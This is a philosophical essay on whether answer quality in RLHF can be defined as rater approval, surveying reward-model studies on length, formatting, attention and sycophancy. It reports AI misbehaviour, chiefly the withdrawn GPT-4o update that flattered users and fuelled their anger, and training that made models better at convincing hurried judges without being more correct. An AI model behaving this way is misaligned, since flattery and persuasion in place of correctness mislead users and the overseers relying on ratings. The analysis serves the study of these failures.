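In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences only indicate what is good. They object to the "preferentist" approach, which treats people's preferences as an adequate representation of their values and as the target for AI systems. They say a preference is just an ordering of two options. It could be a disposition to choose one, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered. None of these tells us why someone prefers that option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences from reasons and values.

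They apply this directly to reward models. Developers normally ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not which answer they would enjoy. So the raters are judging how well an answer meets a standard, and a machine can learn roughly what the standard requires from their choices. This describes raters well when they are told to look for factual errors, but it is less convincing when they are simply asked "Which answer do you prefer?". Coyne notes that we need not interpret that question as a request for evidence about anything.

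Even where raters do apply a standard, that standard may itself depend on people's responses. A rater can be wrong about whether an answer is offensive, but what counts as offensive may still depend on what people in general would find offensive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a good argument that the choices of these particular raters do not make an answer better, but they have not ruled out that the responses of some wider group do.

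Later work mostly agrees that raters' choices differ from their values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences instead. They trace this practice to economics, where the theory of revealed preference holds that we can infer what people value from what they do. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) accepts preferences as evidence about values but denies that they are interchangeable, because a choice made in one context doesn't show everything a person values.

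A sharper disagreement concerns what should replace preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards for each kind of AI system. *Position* (2026), which favours aligning AI with our aspirations and not our flaws, objects to this type of remedy on the grounds that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often harm society, and that people with bad values could negotiate bad standards. It proposes a minimum that no preference can override. Accepting such a minimum means giving up the idea that approval, even negotiated approval, is what makes an answer acceptable.

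### Putting approval in place of "better"

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B, 73 choose A, and someone explains that they chose A because it is better. The meaning of this explanation depends on how we read "better", and therefore on what we take the score to measure.

If A is better in a way that doesn't depend on approval, then "raters preferred A because it was better" is an ordinary empirical explanation. It may be true, but the score can't confirm it, because raters might have responded instead to something that often accompanies good answers, such as neat formatting.

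If being better is a disposition to win, we have to distinguish the result from the tendency, as with the reading group and the publisher:

- 73 of these 100 raters chose A because A is disposed to win against B with such raters.
- A is disposed to win against B with such raters because A is disposed to win against B with such raters.

The statement about the 100 raters is a weak explanation, like "the die landed on six 50 times in 100 because it is loaded", but we learn from it that the result was probably not a fluke or a fault in the website that recorded the choices. The statement about the tendency fails as an explanation. A company that defines quality as approval therefore can't explain why raters tend to favour its new model by saying that the new model's answers are better.

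If "better" refers to the features that cause approval, the company can offer this explanation, but quality then consists in those features, the causal base of approval, rather than in approval itself. The score is also a reliable guide to these features only if the reward model responds to the same features as the raters.

A reward model's score never explains the rater choices used to train the model. The raters made those choices before the model existed, and the choices determined the scores. If one response scores higher than another, the score can at most indicate some other feature of that response that led the raters to prefer it. It may not indicate even that, though it predicts their choices accurately.

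### Predicting choices without explaining them

Imagine a set of training pairs in which accuracy and length always go together. Each pair contains an accurate long answer and an inaccurate short one, and raters choose the accurate long answer 73 times in 100. We fit two simple reward models. One gives an answer 1 point for being accurate and nothing for length. The other gives it 1 point for being long and nothing for accuracy. We then try both on a new kind of pair, in which the accurate answer is the short one. The table gives the predicted probability that raters will choose the accurate answer:

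| | Model that scores only accuracy | Model that scores only length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training pairs: accurate long answer against inaccurate short answer | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| New pair: accurate short answer against inaccurate long answer | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The models do equally well on the training pairs, and would still do equally well on a million more pairs of the same kind. A third model that gives half a point for each feature also predicts 0.73 on the training pairs, but it predicts an even split on the new pair. So the scores don't show whether raters chose the accurate answers because they were accurate or because they were long. To find out, we would have to show raters the new kind of pair.

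Real data are rarely this extreme, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a realistic example of the problem. A complete answer usually needs elaboration, so few answers are both complete and short, and it is hard to tell how much raters care about completeness and how much about brevity. They also ran an experiment with answers that already had marks for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated the choices with a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, so they knew what explained every choice. The reward models received only the texts and the choices.

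When the correlation between the two marks in the training data was 0.6, close to its level in the full dataset, the reward model predicted 67.8 per cent of choices on new pairs of the same sort. On pairs where the correlation was negative, it predicted only 59.7 per cent. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, since a model trained on uncorrelated marks also fell, from 69.3 to 64.5 per cent. But the drop grew steadily as the correlation in the training data rose.

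Reward models trained on the same choices can also differ in this way. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data and found that they diverged on unfamiliar data. Two models that had started from separately trained language models picked different winners from a set of 16 answers more than half the time. When two models disagree like this, at most one can be right about which answer raters would prefer, but their similar accuracy on familiar data gives little reason to trust one over the other.

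*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on the same ambiguity. For example, suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and these doctors all specialise in family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants explanations, or that the patient wants family doctors. In the test, models saw up to 40 choices in which a value, such as avoiding harm, always came with a superficial feature, such as formal language. They then had to predict a choice between one option with the value and another with the feature. Nine models picked the option with the value 30 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They read the examples in a prompt, whereas reward models are trained on theirs, but the evidence was of the same kind.

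The formal language fits the examples as well as the value does, so the examples do not make the value the right answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues count the value as the better guess because they think of deep values as things people want to want, which is close to Lewis's account of valuing. That is a sensible assumption about why most people choose as they do, but it has to come from something other than their choices.

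### What the same 73 per cent can hide

Features are not the only thing that choices leave open. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers raters who have little time and don't notice everything. On this account, three quantities determine how often A wins. The gap is how much better A is than B, by the judgment a rater would reach after taking everything relevant into account. Attention is how far that gap affects the rater's actual choice. The default is any pull towards A that has nothing to do with the gap, such as a liking for its layout. They combine as follows:

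default + attention × gap = the log odds that A wins

A probability of 0.73 corresponds to log odds of 1. Many combinations produce that number:

| Default | Attention | Gap | What is going on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | A is somewhat better, and raters notice. |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | A is much better, but raters only partly notice. |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A is no better, but raters like its layout. |
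| 2 | 1 | −1 | A is worse, but raters like its layout a great deal. |

Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate the three quantities, however many choices we collect. A consistent liking for a certain layout fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, because it works like a bonus added to the score of every answer with that layout. We therefore couldn't tell from the fit that the score partly measured layout.

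Uneven attention can also make a reward model score a worse option above a better one, even when most raters choose correctly in every pair. In an example of Xing's, A is better than B and B is better than C, by equal amounts. Raters choose A over either B or C about 60 per cent of the time, but they choose B over C 88 per cent of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are roughly 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because it is chosen over C much more often than A is.

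This matters for anyone who reads scores as a summary of what raters are disposed to choose. A is better than B if we define "better" by the disposition, but worse if we define it by the score. So a company does not avoid Johnston's argument by identifying quality with its reward model's score. It can now say "Raters chose A over B because A scores higher" without misusing language, but in this example the claim is false.

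### Whether quality drops out of the explanation

Suppose raters used to split evenly between a company's answers and a rival's, and now choose the company's answers 73 per cent of the time. The company would like to say that raters now prefer its answers because the answers have improved. It can't give that explanation if it has defined quality as approval, because the improvement would then just be the increase in approval. The definition also leaves no difference between producing better answers and producing more popular ones.

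The company can reply that it has a better explanation, which is that raters now prefer its answers because they contain fewer errors. It can test this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that researchers deliberately vary one feature at a time instead of relying on whatever comparisons users happen to produce. If raters still choose accurate answers when these are short, accuracy helps to explain their choices, which length alone can't fully explain. This explanation doesn't mention quality, and neither does the explanation that people approve of an essay because its argument is clear.

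One might object that some of the relevant features are themselves matters of value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that evaluative concepts such as helpfulness are not simple observable features. To judge whether an answer is helpful, a rater must work out what the user is trying to do and whether the answer furthers it. If raters choose an answer because it is helpful, value may seem to be part of the explanation again.

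The definition of quality as approval applies only to the overall verdict that one answer is better than another. An answer's helpfulness can still explain why raters approve of it, just as clarity can explain why they approve of an essay. This is because helpfulness doesn't depend on approval. A recipe that leaves out the baking powder does not help someone bake a sponge cake, even if every rater approves of it.

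Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people reach such verdicts by assessing each option by several standards, weighing the results against one another where they can, and then deciding. On this account, a rater chooses A because they judge it better overall. We can explain that judgment by A's accuracy and helpfulness and the weight the rater gives each, without adding that A really is better overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention that some psychologists doubt whether reasons cause our actions at all, and reply that reasons can still justify them. Justification would be enough for their purposes, but Johnston's premise needs a cause.

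What the company still needs is a way to tell the features that ought to win approval from those that merely do.

### Approval won by merit and approval won by flattery

Suppose people send an AI system their plans for opening a café and ask what is wrong with the plans. One answer points out that the plan leaves out the rent. Another calls the plan inspired and suggests a nicer font. The same people rate the answers, and they choose the flattering one 73 per cent of the time.

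If being better is defined as being disposed to win with these raters, then the flattering answer is better, and we can't say, as we wanted to, that it won although it was worse. That would be a contradiction. Explaining the win by the answer's features doesn't help, because it treats praise as the same kind of cause as accuracy.

The natural remedy is to define "better" by the choices of raters in better conditions. They might be people who did not write the plan, have run a café, and have an hour to check the figures. Suppose 73 per cent of these raters would choose the answer about the rent. It is then the better answer, and we can say that the people who wrote the plans chose the other one because of its praise and not because it was better. That explanation is informative and could have been false, so better conditions restore the contrast between merit and flattery for ordinary raters.

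The better conditions don't restore the explanation for the raters who are in them. On this account, we can't say that the café owners are disposed to choose the answer about the rent because it is better. Nor can we say that they, too, might be choosing the worse answer because it flatters them, even though they might be. People who have run cafés may like to hear that only people with experience should open one. If we add a condition to exclude flattery, the same doubt can arise about the remaining raters, as it did for readers of an essay.

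Xing defines the gap as a difference in deliberative reward, the evaluation that the developers want a rater to make after processing all the relevant information "under the intended criterion". If the criterion is quality, the better answer is just the one that raters would choose if they judged quality correctly, which is a "whatever it takes" condition. If the criterion is something definite, such as accuracy, the description is substantial, but then accuracy makes the answer better and the raters only detect it.

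Flattery can also work slowly, by changing what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through using AI systems, and that satisfying their expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects them or succeeds by changing what they want. After a year with a system that praises every plan, even calm and well-informed people might want praise more than criticism. We could tie the definition to people's preferences before they used the system. This resembles the repair that keeps cruelty bad by tying goodness to our actual dispositions, and it has a similar drawback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people sometimes change their preferences for good reasons, for example by practising an art to appreciate it better. To allow such changes and exclude the others, we need to make another value judgment, about which influences are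 legitimate.

A good definition of "better" would not by itself improve the score. A reward model fitted to the choices of people who wrote the plans will predict what such people choose, whatever the company means by the word. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and a model fitted to that rater's choices will tend to reward it too. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes a more general mismatch, in which engineers train reward models to predict preferences accurately but ultimately want a good language model.

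Collecting more choices of the same kind is a poor remedy. Xing shows that the number of choices needed to tell which answer is better grows rapidly as raters' attention falls, even if they have no bias towards either answer and we know how attentive they are. Halving their attention roughly quadruples the number, and if they don't notice the difference at all, no number is enough. A company that cares about the missing rent would do better to hire fewer raters and pay them to check the figures.

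## Studies of why raters approve

Researchers can't tell from raters' choices alone what the raters liked about an answer. They therefore compare winning and losing answers, rewrite an answer and ask raters to judge again, or check the winning answers against answers known to be correct. Someone who defines quality as approval can accept many of the results, such as the finding that raters favour long answers. A finding that an answer misled raters is harder for that person to accept, because it seems to depend on the assumption that the answer the raters rejected was better.

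### Features that go with approval

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven collections of preference data for features that predict approval, without deciding beforehand what to look for. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. For each pair of answers, they converted both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a small neural network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. A language model gave each feature a short label, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which the feature was strong. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning against a rival of the same length.

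On LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. Raters' preferences differed between collections. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic. Predictions based on all the features together achieved about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing, so the features capture much of what a reward model learns, in a form people can read.

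These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure the features cause the choices. For example, in a collection called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often. When Movva and colleagues read the answers, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The raters were probably objecting to the irrelevance rather than to environmentalism, since three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model trained on their choices might give a lower score to an answer about sustainability even when someone had asked about it.

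Some raters had also written down why they chose an answer. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60 per cent of these explanations matched at least one feature that applied to the pair, compared with 33 per cent for features that did not apply. This is fairly good evidence about the raters' reasons but weaker evidence about causes, because people are often wrong about what caused their choices.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct a computer's guesses about their reasons. In two experiments, 450 people made 20 choices each about moral dilemmas, and 449 made 20 choices each between films. After each choice, one group saw three inferences about their preferences (for instance, that they like emotional depth in a film) and could keep or remove each one. These corrections improved predictions of the person's other choices by 4.5 percentage points for the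 dilemmas but made no reliable difference for the films. Even for the films, people preferred the summary of their tastes that took their corrections into account. So people can endorse an account of their own preferences that predicts their choices no better than one without their corrections.

None of this requires a standard of quality apart from approval, and neither does *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), which gives a reward model four readable features in addition to the text: the answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the question, and whether it refuses the request. Adding all four helped much more than adding any one alone, but the study leaves the question of which features cause raters' preferences to later work.

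### Changing one feature at a time

Comparing answers that differ in little besides one feature helps show whether that feature causes approval. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made such comparisons for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one of these features. Because rewriting can introduce other changes, the model then rewrote the new version to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewritten versions. They collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature and had four reward models score the same pairs.

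On average, the exaggerated features correlated slightly negatively with the raters' choices (−0.12) and moderately positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36). The reward models disagreed with the majority of raters on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15 per cent of those about lists. So even if we know which features cause a high score from a reward model, we may not know why people approve.

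Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 pairs of answers from the data used to train these reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54 per cent of the time. They chose jargon less often in the rewritten pairs, where little else changed. The reason may be that jargon usually accompanies something else that raters like, such as signs of expertise, much as length accompanied accuracy in the earlier example of the two reward models. The difference could also arise because the questions were different and an exaggerated feature is easier to notice.

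The votes on rewritten pairs are better evidence of what causes approval than correlations in ordinary data, but interpreting them still doesn't require an independent standard of quality. When Bharadwaj and colleagues call the reward models "miscalibrated", they mean that the models disagree with the majority of three raters. Someone who thinks quality is approval can agree that this is a fault, because a reward model is supposed to predict approval.

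A newer method explains only reward models. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to say why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested each explanation by adding the feature it mentioned to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the lower score rose and the higher one fell. For one reward model, the best version's explanations predicted the preferred answer 92 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent passed the test in both directions. Clumsy rewriting may explain some failures. Even so, an explanation can predict a preference well without identifying a feature that affects the score when changed.

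He and colleagues then used the explanations to look for biases. One feature that could raise scores was decisive wording, such as "You should expect around 70% accuracy" instead of "You can expect around 70% accuracy". Saying that such wording raises a score makes only a causal claim about the reward model. Calling it a bias also requires a standard of quality, because it implies that the wording adds little of substance. Language models helped make that judgment in this study.

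Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from such a judgment, assuming that an answer's true reward depends only on "causal" attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and not on "spurious" ones, such as length and formatting. They ask a language model to list the causal attributes for a question and to write versions of an answer that are better or worse in one of them. They then train the reward model to prefer the better version, and to treat two answers as tied when they are paired with an unrelated question, since neither is useful there.

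This training raised one model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2 to 87.8 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for an earlier method of removing spurious influences. But Srivastava and colleagues built into the training the assumption that accuracy causes people's approval and length does not, and the language model filled in the details. The experiment shows that training on this assumption helps a reward model agree with the test's verdicts, but it doesn't establish that the assumption is true.

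They do offer a way to separate causal from spurious attributes without assuming what quality is. They suppose that if we repeated the whole process with different raters and different sources of answers, the link between causal attributes and reward would stay the same, while correlations with spurious attributes might change. A defender of response-dependence could adopt this idea and say that an answer is better if it has more of the features that reliably win approval from any group of raters. But most people enjoy praise, and if flattery reliably wins approval, it would count as a cause of quality under this test.

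### Agreement, confidence and known answers

Researchers have studied flattery mainly as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what the user believes even when it is false. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data in 2023 and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. We can describe this correlation without any standard other than approval. We need another standard only if we add that raters preferred agreement to the truth.

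Raters chose the more sycophantic answer in the rewritten pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* only about half of the time. This may not count against a causal reading of Sharma's result, because the raters were judging replies to opinions that a researcher had supplied, such as that modern art is lazy, so they were not the ones being flattered. It would not be surprising if people liked flattery more when it was about their own opinions, as it is when they rate a chatbot's replies to their own questions.

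Later work traces what happens when a reward model picks up a preference for agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction in which training shifts a language model depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and the reward. Suppose that, before training, the model agrees with the user in a proportion p of its answers. The covariance is then:

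p(1 − p) × (average score of answers that agree − average score of answers that don't)

If answers that agree with the user score even slightly higher on average, a small amount of training makes agreement more common. Shapira and colleagues also work out when a bias in raters' choices produces such a gap in scores. In their computer experiments, gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. This causal result about training applies whether or not the users are right, so only the complaint that the model has become *sycophantic* requires a standard of truth.

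*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers to measure how often reward models score agreement with the user above truth. For each of five reward models, the study kept only the questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then gave the highest score to an answer that agreed with the user between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Since the suggestion was the only change, it caused the switch. Even without an answer key, we could call this a fault because a user's guess shouldn't change which answer scores highest, but we would need the key to say which of the two answers was wrong.

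This fault may be hard to remove without losing something useful. Fein and colleagues tried to subtract the part of each reward model's internal activity associated with agreeing, but they could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right or making some other sacrifice. Subtraction worked better for biases about length. An older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, penalised correct answers for being long.

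In 2023, Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive answers sounded and found that raters reported fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. Because the researchers varied the assertiveness themselves, this is evidence that it caused the difference. That raters *report* fewer errors is a fact about their responses, but to say that they *miss* errors, we need to know which statements are false. Fein and colleagues have since found a related effect in reward models. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five models also preferred a blunt wrong answer to the same wrong answer with the hedge.

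Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human feedback and asked people with limited time to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The training caused the models to become better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The finding depends on a standard of correctness separate from the judges' approval. Without known answers, the researchers would have seen approval rise and had no reason to think that anything had gone wrong.

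### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began to withdraw it within days because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

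Before releasing the update, OpenAI heard from some expert testers that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Its usual tests looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The case offers some evidence about causes but is far from conclusive. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part. Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once, so it did not isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI's explanation is still plausible, because it fits the result of Shapira and colleagues and because the people giving the ratings were the people the model was flattering.

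If quality were the approval of the users who tried the update, releasing it would not have been a mistake. OpenAI appeals instead to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company gave a different reason, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This suggests that users' later approval could be the standard. If a user still enjoyed the flattery after a year, it would be a fault by the Model Spec but not by the standard of later approval.

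### Whether an expert's check is only more careful approval

Someone who defines quality as approval can reply that we only ever compare approval with more approval. An answer key lists answers that someone approved, and an expert who rejects an answer is just disapproving of it. On this view, when researchers say that an answer misled raters, they mean that hurried raters approved of an answer that more careful people would reject.

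This description fits some of the evidence fairly well. Bharadwaj and colleagues use a majority vote as their standard, and OpenAI's first explanation compares approval now with approval later. But it doesn't fit a mathematics test well, because the right answer there doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. If the answer key gives 350 as the number of eggs in 12 boxes of 30, the key is wrong even if every expert who checked it approved.

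The defender can accept this, because a theory of what makes an answer *good* need not also be a theory of what makes it *correct*. Wen's judges were trying to tell whether answers were correct, and they made mistakes. Calling these mistakes requires a standard of correctness that does not depend on the judges' approval, but it does not require such a standard of quality. Approval may still be what makes a correct answer better than an incorrect one, if people would withdraw their approval once they learned of the error. So the finding refutes the view that correctness is whatever raters accept, but it does not refute a response-dependent account of quality that appeals to well-informed raters.

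The same distinction helps explain why we trust careful approval. An expert who checks the figures in the café plan counts as more careful because checking can catch errors, such as the missing rent. We can explain why the expert's verdict should count for more than the café owner's by pointing to the rent, without assuming anything about the overall quality of the reply.

Such an answer is harder to give about tone. OpenAI describes its expert testers as experienced model designers who have "internalized the Model Spec", and says that their work involves judgment and taste. Their unease may well deserve more weight than the users' enjoyment. But we can't explain why by saying that the Model Spec is right because careful people approve of it if we also count people as careful because they have absorbed it. That would be another "whatever it takes" condition. The defender has to describe careful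 judges of tone in other terms, perhaps as people who have used the model for months and have seen how its praise affects their decisions.

A case from LMArena is more difficult still, because more time and information might not have changed the votes. Movva and colleagues found that voters there tended to reject refusals, often in favour of toxic content. The researchers took up to 1,000 pairs in which this pattern was strongest and swapped the winner and the loser before training a reward model. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9 to 46 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and its other abilities did not get worse. Unlike Wen's judges, these voters need not have made a factual mistake, since many presumably wanted the toxic content and could see that they had received it.

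If swapping the votes made the data better, then the careful approval of those voters can't be the standard. The defender could appeal instead to the people whom the content might harm, or to the public as a whole, but would then have to say why their approval counts for more. The natural answer, that they are right about toxic content and the voters are wrong, assumes a standard apart from anyone's approval. The defender could also follow Railton and say that the refusals are better for the public and worse for the voters. That is consistent, but it means that the researchers who swapped the votes took the public's side against the voters rather than correcting an error.
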